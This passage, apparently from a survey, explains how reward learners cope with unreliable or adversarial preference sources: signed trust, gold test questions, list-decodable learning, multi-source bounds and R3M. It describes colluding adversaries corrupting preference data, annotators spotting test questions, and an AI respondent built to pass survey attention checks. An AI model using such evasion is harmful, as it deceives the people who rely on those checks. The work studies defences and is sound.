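where ΔR = R_i − R_j, and y is 1 if the source chose clip i and 0 if it chose clip j. Let i be the clip with the higher score, and let the gap be 1. The average push on α is then how often the source picks the higher-scoring clip, minus how often the model expects it to.

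| Current trust α | Reliable source (β = 1) | Random source (β = 0) | Reversed source (β = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.23 | −0.46 |
| 0.5 | +0.11 | −0.12 | −0.35 |
| 0 | +0.23 | 0 | −0.23 |
| −1 | +0.46 | +0.23 | 0 |

Trust in the reliable source rises to 1, trust in the random source returns to zero whether it is positive or negative, and trust in the reversed source falls to −1. When trust (α) is negative, an answer in favour of clip i raises the score of clip j, as in BoRaEM. Answers about clips with a large gap (ΔR) change trust more, because ΔR multiplies the whole expression.

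The table shows the average push on each source's trust with the reward held fixed. In real training, each step uses a small random batch of answers and the reward keeps changing, so Hosseini and colleagues do not claim that a random source's trust must settle at exactly zero. The table also assumes that the learned reward ranks the clips correctly. If it ranks them backwards, the same answers push the trust of honest sources below zero and that of reversers above zero.

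### Keeping the training stable

The formula needs several adjustments to work in practice. Trust multiplies each answer's effect on the reward network, and every trust value starts at 0.01, so the network would hardly learn at first. Later, a consistent source's trust could grow without limit, and a few answers that the network predicts badly could dominate its training.

TriTrust-PBRL therefore applies tanh to each trust value, which limits it to between −1 and 1, and divides the result by the largest absolute value among the sources. Every source then starts with a trust of 1, and at least one source always has a trust of 1 or −1. Because tanh flattens out at large values, raw values of 2 and 4 become 0.96 and 0.999, so consistent sources have similar influence.

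Normalisation alone leaves noisy sources with too much influence while their trust is still falling. A source with a trust of 0.2 would still push the reward a fifth as hard as a source with a trust of 1. The method adds a confidence weight to each source's answers:

w_k = K |t_k| / Σ |t|

where K is the number of sources and t_k is the source's trust after tanh. If four sources have values of 1, 1, 1 and 0.2, their weights are 1.25, 1.25, 1.25 and 0.25. The noisy source now pushes only 4% as hard as a reliable one. A reverser with a trust of −1 keeps its full weight, because the formula uses absolute values.

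Because the confidence weights depend on trust, gradient descent could reduce the reward network's error by shifting weight away from whichever source has the hardest questions. Hosseini and colleagues prevent this by updating the reward network with the trust values and weights frozen, and updating the trust values separately with the reward gaps frozen. The trust update ignores the confidence weights, so a source whose weight has dropped to almost nothing can still regain trust if its answers begin to fit.

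These details strongly affected the results of an experiment with a simulated walking robot, in which two of the five sources were reliable, two were random and one reversed its answers. With all the adjustments, the robot's return, the total true reward it collects in an episode, reached about 950 out of a possible 1,000. Without the confidence weights, it levelled off at about 550. With a Dawid–Skene-style probability of reversal in place of signed trust, it reached about 850, but the robot learned more slowly and its return fell to roughly 700 near the end.

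### Why the answers cannot settle the sign

Allowing negative trust creates the sign ambiguity. Suppose the learner believes that clip A is better than clip B by 1 point, that Ana has a trust of 2 and that Ben has a trust of −2. It predicts that Ana will choose A 88% of the time and Ben 12% of the time. It would make the same predictions if it believed that B is better by 1 point, that Ana has a trust of −2 and that Ben has a trust of 2.

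The same is true for any number of clips and sources, because negating the reward and every trust value leaves each product α(R_i − R_j) unchanged. Both explanations therefore fit any set of answers equally well, so collecting more answers cannot distinguish them.

The ambiguity goes away if the learner doesn't allow negative trust. The direction that the more informative camp supports then fits the answers better, because the learner can at most ignore the other camp. But the learner also can't learn from an adversarial source by inverting its answers.

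Jin and colleagues point out the ambiguity and handle it by starting every source with the same positive reliability, which amounts to assuming that most sources are trustworthy. Their results suggest that this can fail when answers are scarce. In one setting, each source answered about 76 questions. With honest sources, the signed model ordered 90% of pairs correctly on average, with a standard deviation of less than 3 points between runs. Reversing a third of the sources lowered the average only to 85%, but raised the standard deviation to 19 points. Upside-down rankings in about six of every hundred runs would produce roughly that average and spread.

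BoRaEM starts the same way. Shejole and colleagues report that a negative start of the same size performs identically, and they attribute this to the symmetry. But the symmetry guarantees only that the two solutions fit the answers equally well. A negative start should by itself reverse the ranking, so some other step in the procedure presumably restores the sign.

### How a zero start lets the majority decide

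How training begins determines the sign in TriTrust-PBRL. Hosseini and colleagues set the last layer of the reward network to zero, so every clip starts with the same score. Because the gaps between scores are zero, the answers can't yet change any source's trust. The reward network does start to learn, equally from all sources, because each has a normalised trust of 1.

The first step is therefore close to an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. With three sources at β = 1 and one at β = −1, about 62% of the pooled answers to a question with a true gap of 1 are right, so the reward starts moving in the right direction. The reverser's answers then conflict with the reward, and the trust assigned to it falls. Once that trust is negative, the reverser's answers support the same reward as the other sources' answers.

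With one reliable source and three reversers, only 38% of the pooled answers are right. The learned reward starts to move in the wrong direction, so the reliable source looks like a reverser and the learner inverts its answers. The learner can also invert the answers of an honest person with unusual taste, even when no source is adversarial.

Hosseini and colleagues state the requirement as a reliable majority, meaning that reliable sources outnumber adversarial ones. Random sources count for neither side. But counting sources is accurate only if they are about equally consistent and answer about the same number of questions. Two reliable sources with β = 0.25 are each right 56% of the time on a gap of 1, and an adversarial source with β = −2 is right 12% of the time. Their pooled answers are right only 41% of the time, so the single adversarial source would set the direction. An adversarial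 source that answers far more questions than the others could do the same.

### What the identifiability theorem requires

A model is identifiable if perfect knowledge of the answer probabilities would determine its hidden numbers. Hosseini and colleagues prove that theirs is identifiable up to a change of scale, a change of zero point and the sign. If two sets of rewards and trust values predict the same probabilities for every comparison in the data, then

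R′ = aR + b and α′_k = α_k / a

for some number b and some non-zero number a. Dividing by the largest trust value forces a to be 1 or −1, so only the sign and the harmless choice of zero point remain open.

The proof requires that comparisons by sources with non-zero trust link all the clips, directly or through other clips. Shared comparisons, each between two clips with different rewards, must also link all of those sources, directly or through others among them.

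A small example shows why overlap matters. Ana compares only clips 1 and 2 and usually picks clip 1. Ben compares only clips 2 and 3 and usually picks clip 2. If both are honest, the order is 1, 2, 3. If only Ben reverses his answers, clip 2 is the worst of the three, and if only Ana reverses hers, clip 2 is the best. If both do, the order is 3, 2, 1. Their answers are consistent with all four cases. If Ana and Ben had also answered the same question and tended to agree, the learner could conclude that either both are honest or both reverse their answers, which leaves only the orders 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1.

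The robot experiments do not meet this condition, because each source judges a separate set of pairs. The sources are connected only through the shared reward network. Training the network on Ana's answers also changes the scores of Ben's clips, since similar movements tend to get similar scores. Hosseini and colleagues describe this effect as an aid to training, not as part of the identifiability result. How well it works depends on the network and on how similar the clips are.

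Asking several sources some of the same questions would restore the overlap. The theorem would still not determine how many answers are enough, because it assumes the answer probabilities are known.

### Tests where the true reward is known

Hosseini and colleagues first tested the method without a robot. They generated 500 artificial clips of 50 time steps, with each step described by 16 numbers, and used a hidden formula to compute the true reward. Each source judged 256 pairs from its own share of the clips. The learner used a formula of the same form with 16 unknown coefficients, which makes the task much easier than training a neural network.

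They compared the zero start with a large random start, in which the typical gap between two clips was 1.4, about as large as the typical true gap. A run counted as successful if the correlation between the learned and true rewards was above 0.5. The table gives the share of 200 runs that succeeded.

| Sources | Large random start | Zero start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 18% | 100% |
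| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 62.5% | 0% |

When the trust values started at zero and three sources were reliable, the values also separated as intended. With an adversary as the fourth source, trust averaged 0.84 for the reliable sources and −0.84 for the adversary. With a random fourth source, trust in that source stayed near zero.

The 18% is striking because that group contains no adversary. Plain Bradley–Terry would have found the right direction easily, but signed trust usually failed from a bad start. Hosseini and colleagues explain that a large random reward points in an arbitrary direction before the learner has used any answers, and trust then adapts to that direction.

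That explains why the majority no longer determines the direction, but an arbitrary direction should be right about half the time. Instead, the results tend to go against the majority, even when the majority is adversarial. A plausible reason is that every raw trust value starts at only 0.01. A large random reward makes confident predictions that are no better than chance, so gradient descent lowers the trust of every source. The first steps could push all the trust values below zero, after which the reward network would learn from inverted answers. A rough calculation from the published step size suggests that this becomes possible when the typical starting gap is somewhat more than 0.5.

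The results fit that estimate. With starting gaps of up to 0.5, at least 92% of runs succeeded in every group where reliable sources outnumbered adversaries. Success rates fell sharply at a gap of 1.4, and at 6 none of the runs with three reliable sources and one random source succeeded. Hosseini and colleagues estimate that an ordinary neural network has a gap of about 0.25 to 0.5, so a developer who skipped the zero start would probably be safe, but without much margin.

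A larger test covered all 66 ways to divide ten sources into reliable, random and adversarial ones, with 100 runs for each. When the learner started from zero, it found the right direction in about 99% of runs where reliable sources outnumbered adversarial ones. When the two were equal in number, the result was close to chance, and when adversarial sources outnumbered reliable ones, the learner settled on the wrong sign. Random sources made little difference, although a large number of them made the results less clear-cut near the tie. When the learner started from large random values, it succeeded in only about 57% of runs, even with a reliable majority.

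Hosseini and colleagues then returned to three reliable sources and one adversary, but weakened the adversary by setting its β to −0.5 or −0.25. The zero start still found the right direction in every run, and the trust placed in the adversary was negative in proportion to the adversary's strength.

The learner ignored or slightly trusted adversaries that mixed honest and reversed answers at random, rather than inverting them. When an adversary reversed half of its answers, the learner's trust in it settled near zero, which is correct because those answers were effectively random. When an adversary reversed a quarter, trust ended slightly above zero. The tests did not include a source that reverses more than half of its answers, but the gradient suggests that trust in it would become negative.

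Ignoring a source loses information if its reversals follow a pattern, but not if they are random. For example, a source might judge slow movements honestly and reverse its answers about fast ones. If a learner has only one trust value per source, the honest and reversed answers would cancel out.

### Tests with simulated robots

For the full test, Hosseini and colleagues added signed trust to PEBBLE, a standard method in which a robot first explores by itself and then alternates between practising and collecting comparisons. Computer programs that knew the true reward simulated the human sources. The main experiments used four simulated sources, three with β = 1 and one with β = −1 or 0.

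The comparison included two methods designed to handle wrong answers without tracking who gave them. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) checks each answer separately against the current reward model. It learns from answers that are plausible under the model, leaves out doubtful ones, and flips any answer to which the model gives a probability below one in a thousand. MCP augments the preference data to reduce the damage from wrong answers.

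In Sweep-Into, a robot arm has to sweep an object into a target. With one adversary among the four sources, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded in about 85% of attempts. RIME levelled off at roughly half that rate, and ordinary PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. A robot trained directly on the true reward reached 100%.

In Cheetah-Run, where a simulated animal learns to run, TriTrust-PBRL achieved a return of about 800, while RIME, again the best of the other preference-based methods, reached at most 570. On a door-opening task, TriTrust-PBRL kept a high success rate, while PEBBLE's fell sharply. All these results are averages over ten runs.

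The methods differed less when a random source replaced the adversary. On Sweep-Into, every method learned something, and RIME led early, but TriTrust-PBRL later overtook it. On Cheetah-Run, signed trust had an advantage only in the second half of training.

RIME and MCP were not designed for sources that reverse every answer, as Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison may still be fairer than this suggests, because if the questions are assigned at random, one reverser among four sources reverses a random quarter of the pooled answers. Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with random reversal rates of up to 30%, and its success rate on Sweep-Into averaged 52% across five error rates, not far from its result here. RIME lacks information about which source gave each answer, which TriTrust-PBRL uses to detect that the wrong answers come from the same source.

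Unlike TriTrust-PBRL, RIME has been tested with human feedback on a simulated robot task. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to judge a simulated robot's attempts at backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' answers disagreed with a reward function that experts had written, but RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 answers. No one has yet tested signed trust with human feedback on a robot task, and people are unlikely to be as consistent as a program with β fixed at −1.

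The four-source experiments also do not show how much of the gain comes from inverting the adversary and how much from ignoring it. Hosseini and colleagues partly answered this in a study of the walking robot, using five sources and between 500 and 5,000 comparisons, with five runs for each combination. Some of the groups differed only in whether one source was random or adversarial. If the learner merely ignored bad sources, that difference should not matter.

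With 500 comparisons, replacing a random source with an adversary often raised the average return. Two reliable sources and three random ones gave an average return of 263, which rose to 533 when an adversary replaced one of the random sources. Across four such pairs of groups the average gain was 98 points, but most of that came from this one pair. The other three gained about 41 points on average, and one of those three did not improve. With only five runs per group, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The average gain shrank to 36 points at 1,000 comparisons and had largely disappeared by 3,000, when the reliable sources had supplied enough answers by themselves.

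When most sources were reliable, returns were already fairly high at 500 comparisons and mostly stopped rising after 2,000 to 3,000. Extra comparisons did not bring the same improvement when adversaries dominated, because they gave the learner more evidence for a reward with the wrong sign.

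## Using a few trusted answers when most sources may be bad

When adversarial sources outnumber reliable ones, agreement among sources misleads the learner. To correct this, the learner needs trusted answers, which it can rely on from the start because they come from the designer or from someone whose work the designer has checked. Each trusted answer takes the time of a person who knows the target preference, so most projects can collect only a few.

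### Test questions

Many projects use their trusted answers to create test questions, also called gold questions, which they mix in with the ordinary ones. They exclude any source that gets too many of them wrong. *SemStyle* (2018), a study of automatic image captions, required workers to get at least 70% of the hidden test questions right. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of online posts about well-being, every bundle of 30 posts contained three checks, and the researchers dropped the answers of anyone who failed two.

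A screen this short lets many bad sources through. The table gives the chance that a source passes when each question has two options.

| Test questions | Right answers needed | Source right 50% of the time | Right 70% | Right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 78% | 97% |
| 10 | 8 | 5% | 38% | 93% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.6% | 24% | 96% |
| 50 | 40 | under 0.01% | 8% | 99% |

Ten test questions are enough to screen out most sources that answer by coin flip, but separating a mediocre source from a good one takes about fifty. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb from earlier work on estimation tasks that the number of test questions should be the square root of the number of answers a worker gives. A worker who answers 100 questions would get 10 test questions, and one who answers 10,000 would get 100.

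With 1,000 annotators and 20 tests each, the project pays for 20,000 test answers. If the designer checks new work from every annotator instead, the designer's workload grows in proportion to the number of annotators. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) avoids this by arranging workers in a hierarchy, where the designer checks only the top layer and each layer checks the one below.

The kind of test question also matters. Many checks tell annotators which option to pick, which shows only whether someone is reading. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, one annotator passed these checks but hardly agreed with the others on one of the two real questions.

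Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good test question has a near-certain answer and looks like all the others. In their experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a platform for online studies, such questions separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones better than explicit instructions did. To find candidate questions cheaply, they picked the comparisons on which an existing reward model was most certain. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model agreed with the human label in more than 90% of cases among the tenth of comparisons where it was most certain.

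Such shortcuts make the trusted answers less trustworthy, and the method depends on those answers. A test set chosen by a reward model contains that model's biases, and annotators who share them will score well. *SemStyle* added test questions on which all three annotators had agreed. This is reasonable with an honest crowd, but it would let a dishonest majority decide which answers count as correct. Questions with near-certain answers are also easy, so they reveal little about how a source handles close calls.

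Not every developer screens this way. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) compares two influential chatbot projects from 2022. One filtered its workers by measures such as agreement, while Anthropic's team only banned a few people whose work was very poor.

### When a source recognises the test

A source that can spot the test questions can answer those honestly and lie on the rest. If it gets all 30 test questions right, a learner with a mild prior would estimate its accuracy at about 97% and give each of its answers a weight of 3.4, compared with 2.2 for an honest source that is right 90% of the time. The liar would then have more influence than it would have had without the test.

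Workers can recognize test questions more easily when the stock is small and questions repeat. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, show that workers who pool their information can identify likely test questions. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) raises the same concern about one person who runs many fake accounts. *SemStyle* never gave a worker the same test question twice, but the number of test questions then limited how much work each person could do.

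A source can also game the pass mark without recognising any test questions. An annotator who gets a bonus for passing can save effort by aiming just above the mark, where the result stays uncertain. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that the variance of the pass-or-fail result then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 cuts this variance by a factor of about 2.4. If annotators always worked equally hard, the chance of misjudging one would shrink exponentially with n. The researchers recommend using between a few tens and a hundred test questions.

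AI has made simple checks much weaker. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed these checks to catch inattentive people, and boredom does not affect a language model. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of standard checks.

Other kinds of detection may still work. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific's authenticity checker caught all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. The lead author works for Prolific, and chatbots used by real cheats may be harder to catch than those in the test. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), Zhang, Walatka and colleagues ran their own detection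 tests on seven platforms. The results varied widely, so a clean result on one platform is weak evidence about another.

### Why the crowd's answers cannot identify the honest group

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) gives a simple argument that no analysis can make test questions unnecessary when fewer than half the sources are reliable.

Suppose 100 sources rate six chatbot replies, A to F. Forty are reliable and think A and B are the best. Another forty are adversaries who agree to rate E as a reliable source would rate A, F as a reliable source would rate B, and so on. They also imitate the mistakes reliable sources make, at the same rate. The other twenty answer at random.

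The learner sees two groups of forty that are equally consistent internally and make the same number of errors. Relabelling the replies according to the substitution would swap the two groups and leave the data looking the same. Any rule that picks the honest group before the relabelling therefore picks the adversaries afterwards. The learner can do no better than guessing between them, and more ratings from the same sources will not help.

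Guessing which group is honest gets harder as the honest group gets smaller. If only a tenth of the sources are reliable, the adversaries can form nine fake groups, each with its own substitution, and a guess is right one time in ten.

The sign ambiguity of signed trust is a special case in which the substitution reverses the ranking. When the only candidates left are the right reward and its exact opposite, very few trusted answers can identify the right one. If the right reward predicts the designer's choices 85% of the time, the majority of five comparisons picks the correct sign 97% of the time.

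The argument treats the items as labels without content. With real replies, a learner might notice a random substitution, because it would produce preferences that no sensible person holds. But adversaries can choose a substitution that looks sensible, for example by consistently favouring longer or more flattering replies.

### Finding groups that agree

Steinhardt and colleagues use the crowd to narrow down the possibilities, then the designer's judgment to choose among them. Here α is the share of sources that are reliable, not trust as in the previous section. The reliable sources roughly agree on which items are best, so they form a group that contains a fraction α of the crowd. The crowd can contain at most 1/α separate groups of that size. With α = 0.2, the designer has at most five groups to check, however large the crowd is.

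The groups are hard to find because most pairs of sources have not rated any of the same items. If there are 10,000 items and each source rates 50 at random, two sources have an average of 0.25 rated items in common. The algorithm has to link them through the other sources' ratings.

It does this using a hypothetical complete table with a row for each source and a column for each item. An entry is 1 if the item is among that source's favourites and 0 otherwise. In the example with six replies, the table would look like this.

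| Sources | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 reliable | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 adversarial | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 random | varies | varies | varies | varies | varies | varies |

Eighty of the hundred rows repeat just two patterns. A table's rank is the number of independent patterns its rows combine, and large groups that agree keep the rank low. The algorithm therefore looks for a low-rank table that fits the few ratings it has. If every row could differ freely, each source's favourites would be the items it happened to rate highly, including any it rated highly by mistake. Because the table can contain only a few patterns, the algorithm has to estimate each row using other rows that fit the same ratings.

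The algorithm fills the table with numbers between 0 and 1 that maximise the sum of the observed ratings, each multiplied by the matching entry. If the designer wants to select a fraction h of the items, such as the best tenth, each row may add up to at most h times the number of items. Limiting the rank directly would make the problem very hard to compute, so the algorithm instead limits the nuclear norm, which adds up the strengths of all the patterns in the table.

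The limit on each row stops a spammer from gaining influence by rating many items highly. Suppose only a tenth of the items are good. An honest source gives high ratings to a tenth of what it sees. Without the limit, a spammer could give high ratings to a random half and have much more influence. With the limit, both can select only a tenth.

The adversaries can still affect honest rows, but only through the nuclear norm constraint, since every other constraint applies to each row separately. Steinhardt and colleagues set the limit on the nuclear norm high enough to allow the adversaries' patterns as well as the honest one. The main new step in their proof shows that, with this limit, the adversaries cannot push the honest rows far from the right answer.

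### How the designer chooses

Once all the sources have finished, the designer rates some items chosen at random. The algorithm scores each row by how highly the designer rated that row's favourites, keeps the best-scoring fraction α of the rows, and averages them to get a final selection.

The designer picks the test items only after the sources have submitted their answers, so no source could have known which items to answer honestly. The designer then uses the same ratings of those items to judge every source, so the designer's work does not grow with the number of sources, as it would if each one needed its own test.

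The algorithm does not need to identify the honest sources, because an adversary's row scores well only if it recommends items the designer likes, and including a high-scoring row therefore does little harm.

Telling apart two groups whose favourites differ in average quality by ε takes roughly 1/ε² ratings of those favourites. Only about a fraction h of the designer's ratings will be for any one group's favourites, so the designer needs to give about 1/(hε²) ratings in total. If h and ε are both 0.1, that is about 1,000 ratings.

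### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem makes this precise. Quality runs from 0 to 1. In the simplest case there are as many items as sources, and the reliable sources' ratings match the designer's on average. With 99% probability the algorithm finds a set of items, a fraction h of the total, whose average quality is within ε of the best possible set, provided that

- each source rates on the order of 1/(hα³ε⁴) items, and
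- the designer rates on the order of log(1/(αhε)) / (hε²) items.

Neither number depends on how many items there are, as long as the number of sources grows in proportion. If there are twice as many items as sources, each source has to do twice the work, because somebody has to look at every item.

The following table sets h and ε to 0.1 and every unknown constant to 1.

| Reliable share α | Ratings from each source | Ratings from the designer |
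|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 million | 5,500 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 million | 6,200 |
| 0.1 | 100 million | 6,900 |

Each time α halves, the sources' work grows eightfold, while the designer's grows by about an eighth because it depends on α only through the logarithm.

The theorem's figures are too large to use for budgeting, because nobody is going to rate a million items. Even with α at 0.4 and both h and ε relaxed to 0.3, the formula requires about 6,400 ratings from each source. Steinhardt and colleagues say that their requirement for the sources is probably not the best possible, and that the true one might be closer to log(1/α) / (min(α, h)ε²), which would be about 1,600 for the middle row of the table. The number of trusted ratings the designer must supply can be reduced much less, because the paper shows that when α is no larger than h, any method needs on the order of 1/(hε²) of them.

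With the settings in the table, the method saves the designer no work on a project with fewer than about 5,000 items, because the designer could rate them all instead.

The guarantee also rests on assumptions about the reliable sources, though it makes none about the others, who may collude and may know exactly how honest people answer. Reliable sources must make independent errors. They must also broadly share the designer's ranking, in the sense that whenever the designer rates item i above item j,

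r_i − r_j ≤ L (A_i − A_j) + ε₀

where r is the designer's true rating and A is the rating that the source would give on average. This allows some sources to be harsher than others. If quality is simply good or bad and each source is right 60% of the time, L is 5 and ε₀ is 0.

The general theorem bounds the loss in quality by (L + 1)ε + ε₀, so guaranteeing a small loss can require much more work from the weak sources. With L = 5, keeping the loss below 0.1 requires an ε of about 0.017, which multiplies the sources' work by nearly 1,300 compared with ε = 0.1. The ε₀ term matters even more for preference data. If the reliable sources all add 0.3 to the rating of any long reply, then ε₀ is 0.3 when L is 1, and collecting more ratings cannot bring the bound below 0.3.

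The designer must also supply a value for α. A value that is too low is safe but increases the work. If the value is too high, the guarantee no longer holds, and the designer could not detect the mistake from the crowd's answers.

### Short lists and trusted answers

The same approach applies to many problems besides ratings. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) calls the first stage list-decodable learning. In this stage, the learner produces a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. If the learner then uses a few trusted examples to pick the right answer from the list, the paper calls the whole process semi-verified learning.

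Choosing from a list of m candidates takes a number of trusted examples proportional to log m, because each example rules out some fraction of the wrong candidates. A larger share of bad sources makes the list longer, but doubling its length requires only a few more trusted examples.

If three trusted examples would be enough to learn from, a learner that has none can repeatedly draw sets of three at random from the untrusted data. When a fifth of the data is good, about one set in 125 will be entirely good, so a few hundred draws will almost certainly produce at least one good candidate.

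In early versions of these methods, when the learner estimated the average of many measurements at once, even the best candidate on the list could be further from the truth than a typical data point is in any one measurement. The learner can use trusted examples to pick the best candidate, but not to make it more accurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) showed that a longer list solves this. For any error ε, a list of about exp(log²(1/α)/ε²) candidates is enough, however many measurements there are, and no method can do much better.

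About log²(1/α)/ε⁴ trusted examples are then enough to identify a candidate within ε of the truth. Averaging trusted examples alone would take about d/ε², where d is the number of measurements, so this method needs far fewer when d is in the thousands. However, the good data must follow a standard bell curve, and the untrusted data and computing time required grow extremely fast as ε shrinks.

*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) applies the idea to crowds and proves that a learner can find a good threshold rule even when most workers are adversarial and the rest make random errors. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) studies the case where most sources are unreliable but each supplies several data points. If each source supplied only one point, fitting a line would seem to take time exponential in 1/α, and grouping the points by source is a way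 to avoid that.

### What knowing the source is worth

Comparing two attackers who each corrupt a tenth of the data shows why grouping helps. The first can change any 10% of the answers, while the second controls 10% of the sources and can change everything they submit.

Suppose honest sources pick the first option on 60% of a large set of similar questions. If an attacker controls a tenth of the sources and always picks the second option, the first option's share of all answers falls to 54%. Without source labels, the learner can't tell this from a case where all the sources are honest and pick the first option 54% of the time.

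Now suppose each source answers 100 of these questions, with labels. Chance alone moves an honest source's figure by about 5 points, so nearly all honest sources fall between 50% and 70%, and the learner can spot and drop a source at 0%. To keep its sources from being dropped, the attacker has to hold them near 50%, which lowers the average only from 60% to 59%. With 10,000 answers per source, the honest range narrows to between 59% and 61%, and the attacker can lower the average by only a tenth of a point.

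An attacker can make a true rate of 60% look like 62% by changing 2% of individual answers. If the attacker can only replace whole sources of 10,000 answers each, they would have to replace about 96% of the sources, because the observed rates of sources that size with true rates of 60% and 62% hardly overlap.

In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) prove a general version for any learner that predicts labels from examples. PAC, short for "probably approximately correct", is the standard definition of successful learning. Classic results show that if an attacker alters each example with 10% probability, no learner can guarantee an error rate below about 11%, even with unlimited data. If the attacker instead fully controls a fixed share of the sources, and that share is less than half, the error can approach the best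 possible as each source supplies more examples.

One method compares every pair of sources by finding the model whose error rates on the two differ most. It trusts a source if this difference is small for at least half of the other sources, then trains on all the data from trusted sources. Since most sources are honest, every trusted source must resemble at least one honest source, so including it does little damage. Checking every model could take far too long, and the proof does not cover computing time.

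Let b be the share of bad sources, g the number of good ones and s the number of examples from each. The extra error is then, up to constants and logarithms,

1/√(gs) + b/√s

With 90 good sources, 10 bad ones and 400 examples each, this comes to an error of about 0.01. An honest source learning alone would have an error of about 0.05, so it gains from pooling its data even though some of the other sources are malicious.

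Konstantinov and colleagues also show that the learner's success depends on knowing which source each example came from. If the learner merges all the data first, as many projects do, then for some problems the error exceeds b/(8(1 − b)) at least one time in twenty, however much data there is, even though the attacker is still restricted to whole sources. That bound is small, about 1.4% when b is 10%.

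Adding more sources does not make up for having few answers from each. If the share of bad sources stays fixed, some error on the order of b/s can remain however many sources there are. When millions of users each click once, labels showing which user gave each answer do not protect a preference dataset, because corrupting a source has the same effect on the learner as corrupting one answer.

### Faster methods for untrusted batches

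Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, had already worked out the best possible accuracy when the learner only estimates how often each of several outcomes occurs. Their example is a phone company that learns people's typing habits while a few users try to corrupt its autocorrect. If a share b of users are bad and each user provides s samples, the unavoidable error is proportional to b/√s, as in the example with the 60% figure. If honest users differ from the target by up to η, an error of about that size remains too. This is a significant limit for learning preferences, because honest people's preferences differ.

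Their method was far from practical. The proof required b to be below 1 in 900, and the running time grew exponentially with the number of outcomes in one version and with the number of samples per user in another. They also note that no method works once half the users are bad, because of the same symmetry as in the permutation argument.

*Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) presents a much faster method that works when fewer than half of the sources are bad. For a given group of outcomes, the method calculates the fraction of each source's samples that fall in the group, then takes the median of these fractions. A source scores zero if its fraction is as close to the median as chance would normally put it. Otherwise, its score is the square of its distance from the median. The method then deletes sources at random, favouring those with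 high scores, until the total score is low enough. Each source it deletes is adversarial with a probability of at least 95%.

The proof covers cases where up to 40% of sources are bad, but its constants are very cautious. When 10% of sources are bad, each source must supply more than about 23,000 samples before the guaranteed error falls below the 10% error that a learner without labels would face. But in simulations with up to 49% of sources bad, the method did nearly as well as one that knew which sources were bad, and it ran in a fraction of a second.

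Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*, give a method that matches the accuracy of Jain and Orlitsky's and also protects the privacy of the people who supply the data. Both methods fall short of the theoretical optimum by a factor of √log(1/b), about 1.5 when b is 10%. Kamath and colleagues prove that a broad class of fast algorithms cannot remove that factor.

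The private version limits how much the result can change when all of one person's answers change. This limit protects privacy and also makes it hard for a few bad sources to corrupt the result. The method still requires knowing which answers came from the same person, but its results can be published without revealing much about anyone's answers.

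## Limiting the harm of bad answers without identifying their source

When answers have no source labels, or each source gives only a few answers, a learner can still give less weight to individual answers that look wrong. It can also limit how much any single answer changes its estimates.

### Treating wrong answers as outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat wrong answers as rare outliers. Their method, R3M, adds a correction δ to the score gap of every comparison:

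P(w preferred to l) = σ(r_w − r_l + δ)

For most comparisons δ is zero. If a source chose an option with a much lower score, a positive δ can account for the answer without any change to the reward. Training charges a penalty of λ for each unit of δ, since otherwise the learner could explain away every answer. For a given reward, the best correction is

δ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − (r_w − r_l), 0)

Suppose that λ = 0.5, which makes the logarithm zero, and that the source chose an option scoring 4 points lower than the other. R3M then sets δ to 4. In ordinary training, this answer would push the two scores with a force of 0.98 out of a maximum of 1, but the correction reduces the force to 0.5. The force can never exceed λ, so R3M limits the influence of a suspicious answer but never removes it.

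Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on three simulated robots with computer-generated answers, and it beat ordinary training in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain was on Hopper, a one-legged robot, at the highest rate of random errors, where R3M raised the return from 36% to 65% of what a robot trained on the true reward achieves. R3M performed poorly when the wrong answers were to the clearest comparisons. With about a quarter of the answers flipped in this way, a running robot reached 21% of the return from training on the true reward, compared with 9% for ordinary training.

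R3M was also tested on two public sets of human preferences. According to an AI judge, it raised DPO's win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. R3M corrected 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons, which suggests that the summary data contained more errors.

R3M's theoretical guarantee bounds the squared error of the reward by a multiple of (s + m)/n, where s is the number of wrong answers, m is the number of rewards to estimate and n is the number of comparisons. If the number of wrong answers stays at 100, s/n shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, but if 10% of answers are always wrong, s/n stays at 0.1 and more data cannot bring the bound below the same multiple of 0.1.

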